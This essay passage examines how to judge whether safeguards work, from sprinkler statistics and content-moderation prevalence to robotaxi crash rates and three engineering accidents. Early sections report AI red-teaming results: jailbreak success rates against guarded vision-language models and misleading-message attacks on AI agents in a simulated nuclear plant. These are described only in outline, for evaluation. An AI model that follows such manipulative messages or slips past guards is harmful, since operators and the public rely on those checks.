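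*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of this work, illustrates the idea with two models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, but o1 answered 70–75% of questions on related knowledge correctly, compared with about 45% for Gemini. By this measure, o1's safety depended more on its refusals, so bypassing them would have mattered more. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the knowledge questions as a proxy because these were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a formal safety evaluation.

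The test without safeguards has its own difficulties. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so someone may have to make a version without refusals. Evaluators may also fail to draw out everything the model can do, in which case a reassuring result reflects weak testing. And someone has to keep the unprotected version from being stolen.

### When a low total is enough

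A deployer may argue that if a system causes little harm, it hardly matters to its users whether the guard or the model keeps the harm low. This is a fair argument as long as the system and the attacks stay the same and the count of harm is accurate. Finding out which is responsible takes extra tests, and a small company might do better to spend that effort on finding harm it has missed.

The reply is much weaker when the deployer changes the model. In the tests where the guard could not read the request, attacks on InternVL3 succeeded 7% of the time with the guard in place. If a company kept the guard but replaced the model with Pixtral, the rate would be 59%. The guard blocked nothing in either case. By checking what share of the refusals came from the guard, the company could have learned before the switch that the 7% rate was due to InternVL3.

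A safeguard that helps one model may not help another. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents ran a simulated nuclear power plant while attackers sent them misleading messages. An attack succeeded if the simulator's state showed that the plant had lost a critical safety function. Adding ten guardrails reduced attack success from 27.1% to 20.2% when GPT-5.4 mini ran the plant. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran it, attack success was 36.4% without the guardrails and 38.5% with them.

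With fewer than 300 runs on each side, that small rise could easily be chance. A clearer difference appeared when the researchers added an AI safety adviser, run by the same model as the rest of the team, to a plant with all its guardrails working normally. Successful attacks on the GPT team fell from 15 in 72 to 1 in 72. On the Claude team they rose from 24 to 31, which could also be chance, but there was no sign of the large benefit seen on the GPT team. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests that the GPT adviser had vetoed, which may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used a single random seed, and they caution that the largest differences need repeating. Their results are still a good reason to retest a guardrail on a new model before assuming it will have the same measured benefit.

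Attacks can change as well. The guard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let through 3% of attacks from a program that recombined stock sentences. When an AI model rewrote the requests instead, 19% succeeded, even though this method used about a thirtieth as many prompts.

A deployer can avoid some of these surprises by measuring total harm again after every change, without working out which component keeps it low. This is practical for a planned model update, but the deployer won't be told when attackers adopt new methods. Knowing which component keeps harm low also helps the deployer decide how much to retest. If the low harm rate comes mostly from the model's own refusals, a new model needs a full set of attack tests before release, even if the guard stays the same.

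## What records of deployed systems count

In testing, evaluators can repeat an attack with the safeguard switched off. Once a system is in use, outsiders usually have only the records that companies, regulators and emergency services keep, and few of those cover both safeguard activations and harm.

### How often sprinklers work

US fire departments record whether a building had sprinklers, whether they operated and whether they were effective. NFPA uses these reports to make national estimates. From 2015 to 2019, according to NFPA Journal (2022), sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires that were large enough to activate them. When they operated, they controlled the fire 96% of the time. The chance that sprinklers both operate and control the fire is therefore:

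0.92 × 0.96 ≈ 0.88

In 1,000 such fires, sprinklers would operate in 920 and control about 883. Of the other 117 fires, sprinklers would fail to operate in 80 and would operate without controlling the fire in 37. Failure to operate is the more common problem, so inspections of valves and water supplies could prevent most of the failures. According to NFPA's reports over many years, sprinklers fail to operate mainly because somebody has shut the system off.

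The 88% applies only to some fires. *U.S. Experience With Sprinklers* (Hall, 2011), an earlier edition of NFPA's analysis, excludes buildings under construction and properties with no sprinklers in the area of the fire. It also excludes "confined" fires, such as one that stays inside a cooking pot, because almost none are large enough to activate a sprinkler. VdS, a German fire-protection body, notes that the figures for 2017 to 2021 also leave out partially protected properties.

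These exclusions are reasonable for judging the equipment, but a family with sprinklers in the hall and not the kitchen might wrongly expect 88% protection from a kitchen fire. Somebody also has to judge afterwards whether each fire was large enough to activate a sprinkler. If an investigator wrongly decides that a fire was too small when the sprinkler was actually broken, the 92% figure leaves out that failure.

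Missing data can matter even more. The *Optimal Sprinkler Report* (2019), which uses British data, reports that sprinklers are 99% effective when they activate. But the effect is known for only 677 of the 945 activations in the data. If sprinklers had failed in all the other 268 fires, the figure would be 71%. That is very unlikely, but the 99% figure applies to all activations only if sprinklers were about as effective in those fires as in the rest.

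### Deaths with and without sprinklers

A controlled fire may still kill someone, so NFPA also compares deaths. NFPA (2017) found that from 2010 to 2014, reported fires killed 87% fewer people per 1,000 fires where a property had sprinklers than where it had no automatic means of putting a fire out. Xplorlabs' *Fire Sprinkler Use and Efficiency* (2024), a fact sheet based on NFPA's data for 2017 to 2021, gives a figure of 90%.

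These numbers are so close to 88% by coincidence. The 88% is the share of larger fires that sprinklers controlled, while the 87% and 90% compare death rates in two groups of buildings. The two groups also differ in many ways besides sprinklers. Most people who die in US building fires die at home, where sprinklers are uncommon. Hotels, hospitals and offices are more likely to have sprinklers, and they also have marked exits and staff who can help people leave.

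Other outcomes show how much the choice of harm matters. In NFPA's 2010–2014 data, the rate of civilian injuries was only 27% lower with sprinklers. For 2015 to 2019, buildings with sprinklers had about 10% of the fires, 1% of the deaths and 9% of the property damage. The ratio of damage per fire with sprinklers to damage per fire without them was therefore:

(9/10) / (91/90) ≈ 0.89

By the same calculation, deaths per fire were roughly 91% lower in buildings with sprinklers, but property damage was only about 11% lower. Many sprinklers are in shops and warehouses, where an uncontrolled fire could destroy more than in a house, so the comparison probably understates their effect on damage and may overstate their effect on deaths. Comparing buildings of the same type and age would be fairer.

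Sprinkler records are still better than most. They separately record how often sprinklers were needed, how often they activated and what effect they had, and someone from outside the sprinkler company visits the scene and counts the deaths.

### Items removed and items seen

Social media companies often report how many posts or videos they have removed. A removal is an activation, and the total says little about how much harmful content people saw. Suppose that in one month users publish 10 million posts that break the rules. The company removes 8 million before anyone sees them, and people view each of the other 2 million 50 times. The next month, users publish 20 million such posts, and the company removes 15 million:

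| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 10 million | 20 million |
| Posts removed | 8 million | 15 million |
| Views of the remaining posts | 100 million | 250 million |
| Share of 100 billion total views | 0.10% | 0.25% |

Removals have almost doubled, but people have seen two and a half times as much prohibited content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls the measure in the last row prevalence. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate.

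To estimate prevalence, a company draws a random sample of views and has reviewers decide whether the content in each view broke the rules. It samples views rather than posts because a post that a million people see can do more harm than one that nobody sees. When YouTube introduced its rate in 2021, it estimated that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of content that broke its rules.

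Prohibited content is so rare that simple random samples have to be large. If reviewers find 5 violations in 10,000 views, the estimate is 0.05%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.12%. A company can get more from the same amount of work by sampling suspicious content more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose its software considers 1% of views suspicious. Reviewers check 5,000 of those views and find 200 violations (4%), then check 5,000 of the other views and find one (0.02%). The estimate is:

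0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.02% ≈ 0.06%

About a third of this total comes from the single violation found in the views that the software classified as clean. If reviewers had missed it, the estimate would have fallen to 0.04%. But without that second sample, the company would have had no information about the violations its software misses.

Facebook's own figures show that removals and prevalence don't always change together. It removed 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020 and 22.3 million in the same quarter of 2021. Over that year, the prevalence of hate speech fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.03%, a drop that the removal counts did not reflect. In the first quarter of 2025, after Meta relaxed some rules and cut back automated enforcement, removals fell sharply, while the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

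Facebook also used to publicise its "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that it had found before any user reported them. For hate speech this was about 97% in early 2021. The rate leaves out posts that Facebook never removed, just as a guard's log leaves out requests the guard didn't recognise. In internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed that year, Facebook staff estimated that the company might act on as little as 3–5% of the hate speech on the platform. The company replied that prevalence was a better measure because Facebook also limits how many people see doubtful posts that it doesn't remove. This is a sound objection to judging Facebook by removals, but it also applies to the proactive rate, which is calculated from removals.

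Prevalence depends on the company's rules, so a company can lower it by permitting more insults, without changing what anyone sees. Because prevalence is an average, it can also hide harm concentrated on a few people, such as a teenager whose feed is full of posts about self-harm. And it measures how often people see prohibited posts, which is only a proxy for how much those posts harm them.

### Disengagements and crashes

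California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel to report disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the car's automated system fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over immediately. The driver is a safeguard, so a disengagement is a safeguard activation. Newspapers have often ranked companies by how many miles their cars drive between disengagements.

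Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the disengagement rate depends on what a company counts. Apple reported 69,510 disengagements in 79,745 miles, or about one every 1.1 miles, while Waymo reported one every 11,017 miles. Partway through the year, Apple began separately counting disengagements that might have prevented an accident or a traffic violation. It recorded 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

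A company can also improve its figure by driving on empty roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before they take over. The second method would make testing more dangerous while appearing to show that the cars had become safer. Waymo and its then rival Cruise both publicly criticised the measure in 2020. The measure is still useful to engineers who study why each takeover happened. But a driverless taxi has no test driver to take over, and the public needs to know about crashes.

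In a 2025 paper, a Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano compared the company's crash rate with that of human drivers, using 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. There were few serious crashes, so the 85% figure has a wide margin of error. Kalra and Paddock calculated that comparing death rates requires far more miles.

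The human benchmark is the hardest part. The Waymo researchers used police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, and tried to match the kinds of road Waymo drives on. Police never hear about some human crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal government. The researchers therefore raised the human injury-crash rate, using a federal estimate that police records miss about 32% of these crashes.

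Suppose Waymo's cars have one injury crash per million miles and police records show three for human drivers. Waymo's rate is then 67% lower. If the records miss 32% of human injury crashes, the true human rate is 3/0.68, or 4.4, and Waymo's rate is 77% lower. Waymo would look safer either way, but anyone comparing small differences would need to know whether the company used the adjusted human rate.

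Critics also object that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. That mix is the right baseline if robotaxis replace the trips people make now, but it is too lenient if the alternative is a sober taxi driver in a new car. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Insurance claims also depend less on whether somebody called the police.

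Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote both studies, so independent researchers should repeat them. But even with a debatable benchmark, a crash rate is much better evidence of safety than a disengagement rate, because it measures what happened to people, including in crashes where the automated system detected nothing wrong.

### An activation as a warning

A single refinery or chemical plant may go decades without a major accident, so its managers can't wait for a reliable accident rate. Many use a standard from the American Petroleum Institute called RP 754, which sorts events into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious leaks and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, including times when an emergency shutdown trips or a relief valve opens. Tier 4 covers weaknesses in daily management, such as overdue training or inspections.

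Plant managers count a successful shutdown as a warning because it means the ordinary controls had already failed to keep the process within its limits. If the demands are rare, engineers can estimate the risk with a simple formula:

accidents per year ≈ demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If a shutdown system fails 1% of the times it is needed, and it is needed once a year, the plant will have an accident about once a century on average. If better controls mean the system is needed only once every ten years, the average falls to about one accident in a thousand years, even though the shutdown system is no more reliable. Ranking plants by their number of successful shutdowns would therefore favor those that lose control most often.

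Fewer activations may mean that the process has become more stable or that a sensor has stopped working. Engineers can tell which by comparing the shutdowns with an independent record, such as pressure readings from another instrument. A reading above the limit without a shutdown means the safeguard failed when it was needed.

A safeguard can also cause harm when it activates. A relief valve keeps a tank from bursting by letting some of its contents escape. If a large release forces neighbours to stay indoors, the plant has to report it as a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event, even though the valve worked as designed.

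Under the standard, companies report Tier 1 and Tier 2 events publicly and use the other two tiers mainly inside each plant. This makes sense because plants have different numbers of safety systems, so their totals are hard to compare, and because managers under pressure to publish low numbers might be tempted to raise the level at which a shutdown trips. But it means the public learns about leaks without learning how often a plant came close to one.

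### Two parental alerts in 450 prompts

OpenAI can alert parents if their teenager appears to be in danger while using ChatGPT, but only in limited situations and only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents cannot read the conversations, and either side can end the link. In a July 2026 update to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI added alerts for cases in which it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. In August it promised alerts about eating disorders as part of *ChatGPT for Teens*, a set of protections that turns on automatically for users the company identifies as under 18.

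In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate experience for teenagers but asked for evidence that the protections worked. Torney works at Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published its own test on October 7 in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026).

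Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports on a test in which testers posed as teenagers and wrote about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. OpenAI sent parents two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, and did not repeat either as the conversations continued. In separate tests on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, the testers received no alerts during conversations that lasted up to an hour.

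OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how its safeguards work. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports the company's explanation that linking accounts can take hours and that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. A company representative told Tech Times that the delay applies only to the first link, because OpenAI has to check that an adult is the teenager's parent. After that, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert.

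Three hours does not settle the dispute, because OpenAI says that linking can take "several" hours. The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so it suspects that OpenAI's system responds to an account's history rather than to the severity of a message. But accounts with a long history may also have been linked for longer, so linking time could also explain the pattern. The testers could distinguish the two explanations by linking some accounts, using them only for homework for two weeks, and then describing a crisis. OpenAI could probably settle the question faster by checking when each test account became active and whether its software flagged the conversations.

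If the new accounts were properly linked, the results are strong evidence of a problem despite the small sample. With no alerts on 12 independent accounts, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an alert is about 22%. If the links were inactive, the results don't measure how well OpenAI's software recognises danger, but they would still show that a family can link accounts and have no protection for several hours, perhaps without knowing it.

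Dividing the two alerts by 251 would not give a valid success rate, because a message that calls for a hotline number does not always justify contacting a parent, and one alert might be enough for several messages in the same conversation. The test used simulated conversations to check whether safeguards activated. No teenager was in danger, so it could not measure harm or whether a parent who received an alert would have helped.

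OpenAI's objection also doesn't explain why, after the teen version launched, ChatGPT left out more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute considered necessary. Those referrals should appear in ChatGPT's own replies, which don't depend on a link to a parent. The institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch and found that some protections had become worse. OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT in between, so the teen version is not necessarily the cause.

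The institute receives money from philanthropists and from technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial control. It had also called on OpenAI to stop marketing the product, so both sides had a position to defend. This is a reason to want the account histories and linking times, so that someone else can check the result.

### What OpenAI's teen report counts

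OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on the same day. According to Geo News, teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. Teenagers with the new version sent more messages about education. OpenAI also reported that users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared.

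The time figures are weak proxies for harm, because a teenager can have a dangerous conversation in ten minutes or spend three hours revising for an exam. Averages also reveal little about the people most at risk. Two per cent of every million teenagers is 20,000, and OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users of all ages.

The figure on reminders is closer to evidence about a safeguard, because it connects an activation (the reminder) to an effect (the break). But it needs a baseline, because many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. If 45% of equally long conversations end that soon without a reminder and 48% with one, the reminder accounts for only three percentage points. OpenAI could measure this with little risk by delaying the reminder by ten minutes for a random group of users.

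### What outsiders would need

OpenAI has published a figure that resembles prevalence. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is an estimate of demands. To judge the parental alerts, outsiders would need the same kind of estimate for teenagers with linked accounts, along with the number of alerts. A company with a million linked teenagers might publish these hypothetical figures for one month:

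| Figure | Number |
|---|---|
| Teenagers in serious danger, estimated from a random sample of conversations | 1,500 |
| Teenagers whose parents the company alerted | 400 |
| Of those, teenagers who were in serious danger | 300 |
| Of those, teenagers whose parents received the alert within an hour | 240 |

The company could truthfully announce that 80% of justified alerts (240 of 300) arrived within an hour. But parents received a prompt alert for only 16% of the teenagers in danger (240 of 1,500), and a quarter of all alerts were false alarms. The 1,500 is the most important number, and it can be estimated only from a sample that includes conversations the software did not flag.

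These figures would still not show whether the alerts prevented harm. Suppose that without alerts, 1 in 50 of the teenagers in danger, or 30 of the 1,500, would seriously hurt themselves that month, and that a prompt alert halves the risk. The alerts would then prevent between two and three injuries a month, while chance would typically move the monthly total up or down by five or six. Researchers would need more than six years of data with alerts, and as many without them, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company reached 80% of the teenagers in danger instead of 16%, researchers would need about three months of each.

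To count injuries, the company would have to work with hospitals or follow up with families who agree to take part. Lawsuits and news stories about people who died after a chatbot urged them to seek help can prove that harm occurred, but not how often. Denying alerts to a random group of teenagers in danger would be hard to defend, but the company could introduce a new type of alert in one region a few months before another and compare the two regions.

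The strongest objection to collecting all this is privacy. Teenagers may stop describing suicidal thoughts if they know that a reviewer might read them or a parent might be told, and some might move to a chatbot with no safeguards. Independent researchers could reduce the first risk by working with conversations from which the company has removed names, and by publishing only totals. The alerts themselves might drive teenagers away, so researchers would need to include those who unlink their accounts or leave the service.

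Some teenagers would be missing even from those figures. The institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13. A real 13-year-old with such an account would have no linked parent and would not appear in a count of teenagers, even if they were harmed.

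## Engineering accidents in which the safeguard activated

Records of deployed systems can show how often safeguards activate and how much harm occurs, but they rarely show why an activation failed to prevent a particular harm. After a major accident, investigators can often work this out from recordings, wreckage and interviews, as they did for accidents at a nuclear power plant, at an oil well and in the air over Germany. In each, a safeguard gave or received the right signal, but a later step needed to prevent the harm failed.

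### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let steam out, as designed. When the pressure fell, the controls signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and the reactor core suffered severe damage.

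At Three Mile Island, electric power held a valve open, and cutting the power signaled it to close. A control room light showed only whether the power was on. When the light went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light would have gone out whether or not the valve moved. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the operators trusted the light and did not heed other signs of a leak.

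BTW Media lists several such signs: a hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the reactor building, water collecting in its sump and falling pressure in the cooling system. But more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to close a second valve on the same pipe, which stopped the leak.

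Meanwhile, the operators had turned down a safeguard that was working. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators judged how much water the reactor had by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Because the relief valve at the top of this tank was stuck open, the level rose even as the reactor lost water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. According to the President's Commission, the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the pumps alone. Their training was partly to blame, but if they had known that water was pouring out, they would have had good reason to doubt that the system was too full.

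Other investigations called operator error the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but argued that operator error did not explain why they were confused. The Commission's view is more useful for preventing another accident, because replacing the crew would not have fixed the misleading light.

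The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. A relief valve had also stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had interfered with the emergency pumps too. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the backup valve was closed after about 20 minutes, so no serious harm occurred. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned in a memo that fuel damage would have been possible, "perhaps probable", at full power. Neither the company nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told other plants what operators should do.

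After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required control rooms to have a positive indication of whether relief valves were open or closed. The indication could come from a reliable position sensor on the valve or a reliable measurement of flow in the discharge pipe. Measuring flow would also reveal a valve that had closed but was still leaking.

Other safeguards limited the harm outside the plant. The President's Commission reported that between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 500,000 times as much stayed in the reactor's main cooling system. Outcome checks would therefore have shown a disaster in the core but a large success in limiting the release of iodine to the surroundings.

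### Deepwater Horizon: blades that closed on a bent pipe

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. A blowout preventer, a stack of devices for closing the well, sat on the seabed. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, which the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares to a massive pair of metal scissors. Its two blades were meant to cut through the drill pipe and then seal the well.

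The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) gives the most detailed account of what the ram did. At about 9:47 p.m., the crew closed a different device, a pipe ram, which seals the space around the drill pipe. This stopped the flow from the well but left the pressure much higher inside the pipe than outside. No pipe is perfectly straight, and on a slight bend the outer wall has a larger area than the inner one, so high internal pressure pushes harder on the outer wall and bends the pipe further. The board calculates that this was enough to buckle the pipe and move it off-centre.

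Oil and gas had already passed the preventer, and the first explosions came about two minutes later. The explosions probably cut the preventer's power, communications and hydraulic supply, which triggered an automatic emergency system called the deadman. The deadman closed the blind shear ram, but part of the bent pipe lay outside the blades. The ram squeezed and punctured the pipe without cutting it completely, and the well began to flow again.

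If this account is right, the ram restarted a flow that another safeguard had stopped minutes earlier. The two safeguards were also not independent, because closing the pipe ram had created the pressure that bent the pipe. The board found a similar conflict with a third device, the annular preventer, a rubber ring that should have sealed the well earlier but leaked. If it had sealed, the pressure would probably have stopped the blind shear ram from cutting even a centred pipe.

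The ram may have closed only because two faults happened to offset each other. The deadman had two control units, either of which could trigger it. In one, faulty wiring had drained a battery the unit needed. In the other, a critical valve had two coils meant to work together, but miswiring made their magnetic fields cancel out. The board believes that the battery for one coil was too weak to work in the cold water, which left the other coil free to open the valve. With good batteries, the valve would probably have stayed shut.

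Routine tests could not reveal most of these problems:

| Test | What a pass showed | What it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly test before the accident | The ram could close at low pressure. | Whether the high-pressure emergency function worked, or whether the ram could cut pipe |
| Deadman test that US rules required after the accident | At least one of the four electronic modules in the control units could trigger the ram. | Whether the other three worked |
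| Manufacturer's factory test | Each module could trigger the ram by itself. | Whether the ram could cut and seal an off-centre pipe |

Before the accident, neither US rules nor industry guidance required any test of the deadman. The board concluded that the manufacturer's test would have caught the wiring faults, but that the later test could have missed them if the batteries were good. The later test checks only whether the whole system activates, so the system can pass with one working module and three broken ones.

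Crews test the ram without a pipe in it because cutting pipe can damage the blades, so there is little evidence about how reliably it cuts. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig used pipe 6⅝ inches wide, which exceeded the manufacturer's latest published limits for the ram. The ram had cut a pipe of that size in June 2003, but one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 95%. Under a Norwegian industry guideline, a preventer should fail less than once in 100 attempts to seal a well around a pipe or with no pipe present, but the guideline sets no such figure for cutting pipe. Showing the same reliability for cutting would take about 300 successful cuts in a row. Even those cuts would provide little evidence about bent pipe if every test pipe was straight and centred.

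Investigators disagree about when the ram closed. On April 22, responders used an underwater robot to trigger it, and video supports the view that it activated then. Drilling Contractor, an industry magazine, reports that earlier investigations assumed the pipe had buckled days into the blowout. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had evidence that most of those investigations lacked, including results from a second, court-ordered round of tests, and it ran its own experiments on a similar valve. The board calls closure on April 20 the most likely explanation but does not rule out the others. BP and the preventer's manufacturer, Cameron, did not provide data the board wanted to check a rival theory that the weight of the pipe above had caused the bend.

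If the board is right, the ram activated within minutes of the explosion but failed to seal the well. If the ram first closed on April 22, the emergency system had failed to activate when it was needed. Either way, the ram closed on an off-centre pipe and the well kept flowing, so better wiring alone would not have stopped the flow.

### Überlingen: two correct instructions and one response

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks signals from nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. At high altitude, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that moment. About 35 seconds before, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

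On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at the same height towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The air traffic controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend. |
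| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend. TCAS instructs its crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew again to descend. |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not notice. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

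All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Boeing's captain had followed the TCAS instruction to descend. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that their TCAS instruction was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Simulations by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions accurately. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed the controller, so the collision might also have been avoided if both crews had ignored TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended as it did, they would have been about 1,100 feet apart.

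TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew goes the wrong way, but the conditions for a reversal were never met. Engineers had developed a change to the software before the accident. According to the simulations, the modified system would have reversed the instructions in time, provided the Boeing crew responded.

Two warnings on the ground also failed to prevent the collision. More than two minutes before it, an alert appeared at the control centre in Karlsruhe, which neighbours the one in Zurich. The Karlsruhe controller tried to phone Zurich but could not get through, because Zurich's main telephone lines were off for maintenance and the backup was faulty. An audible alarm sounded at the Zurich centre 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it. The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested.

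The rules did not make clear whether the Tupolev crew should obey TCAS or the controller. In training objectives sent to governments in 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) stated that pilots should follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. But ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left the choice of action to the pilot's "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide described it as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction.

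DW, the German broadcaster, reported that European officials believed the rules obliged pilots to follow TCAS, while Russian officials said their pilots were expected to weigh both instructions and decide. The BFU concluded that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. That is a fair reading, but given the ban in the Tupolev's manual, unclear rules are only part of the explanation. The BFU also listed the crew's decision to continue descending and the controller's late instruction among the immediate causes.

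ICAO (2003) rewrote the procedure so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Warnings about stalling, wind shear or hitting the ground still take priority. From November 2003, a related change added collision-avoidance policy and training to an international standard for airline operations.

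A clearer rule gives pilots one less reason to ignore TCAS, but checking whether they follow it requires records of what they do. There had been a warning in this case too, in 2001. FlightGlobal reports that a Boeing 747 crew in Japan continued a descent ordered by a controller, despite a TCAS instruction to climb. They came within about 10 metres of another jet, whose crew had followed TCAS and descended. The pilots avoided a collision because they could see each other and swerved.

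### Where the chain broke

These accidents suggest three ways in which harm can follow an activation:

| Type of break | Accident | Measurement that could have exposed it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Command without effect | The controls signalled the relief valve to close, and it stayed open. | The valve's position, or the flow through its discharge pipe, after each command to close |
| Effect too weak | The shear ram closed but did not cut the pipe and seal the well. | Trial cuts of off-centre pipe under realistic well pressure |
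| Warning without the needed response | TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb, and they descended. | The share of TCAS instructions that crews follow correctly, including when a controller contradicts them |

The first measurement is cheap and could be made continuously. Trial cuts are expensive and destroy equipment, but a manufacturer could do them at a test site and use the results to check its calculations for other pipes and pressures. After the accident, computer models indicated that the ram could not have cut the off-centre pipe. Someone could have done that calculation before the accident, but only after considering that the pipe might bend.

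Airlines could measure crews' responses by combining flight recordings with simulator exercises. Recordings show what pilots do in real encounters, but controllers may rarely contradict TCAS in those encounters, whereas a simulator can create the conflict on demand. The Tupolev pilots had taken a course on TCAS without any simulator practice, so nobody had seen how they would respond to contradictory instructions.

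A compliance rate that sounds high can still leave many dangerous encounters, because TCAS works best when both crews respond. Suppose each crew follows its instruction 90% of the time, independently of the other. Both crews would comply in 81% of encounters, and exactly one would comply in 18%:

2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18

Most crews that failed to comply would probably respond late or stay level rather than go the wrong way, so few of these encounters would end like Überlingen. An airline should therefore count manoeuvres in the wrong direction separately. The safety bulletin *ACAS Bulletin 1* describes a crew who tried to avoid a Boeing 747 by sight and descended despite an instruction to climb. The 747's crew followed their own instruction to descend, and the aircraft passed about 100 feet apart in height, so a record of collisions would not include the event.

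An accident can belong in more than one row. The alarm in the Zurich control room was another warning that got no response, and the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started correctly, but operators then reduced their flow. The table lists things to check after a safeguard activates and is not a complete theory of accidents.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write long reports when people die or equipment is destroyed. Usually nobody investigates when a relief valve closes properly or two crews follow TCAS instructions and avoid a collision. A collection of accident reports therefore greatly overstates how often safeguards fail.

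Suppose a safeguard activates 10,000 times and fails to prevent serious harm 50 times. Investigators publish reports on 40 of the failures and 10 of the successes. The safeguard would have failed in 80% of the reported cases, although its real failure rate was 0.5%. More reports chosen in the same way would not correct the error. Researchers can estimate a success rate for sprinklers from US records because fire departments also report the fires that sprinklers controlled.

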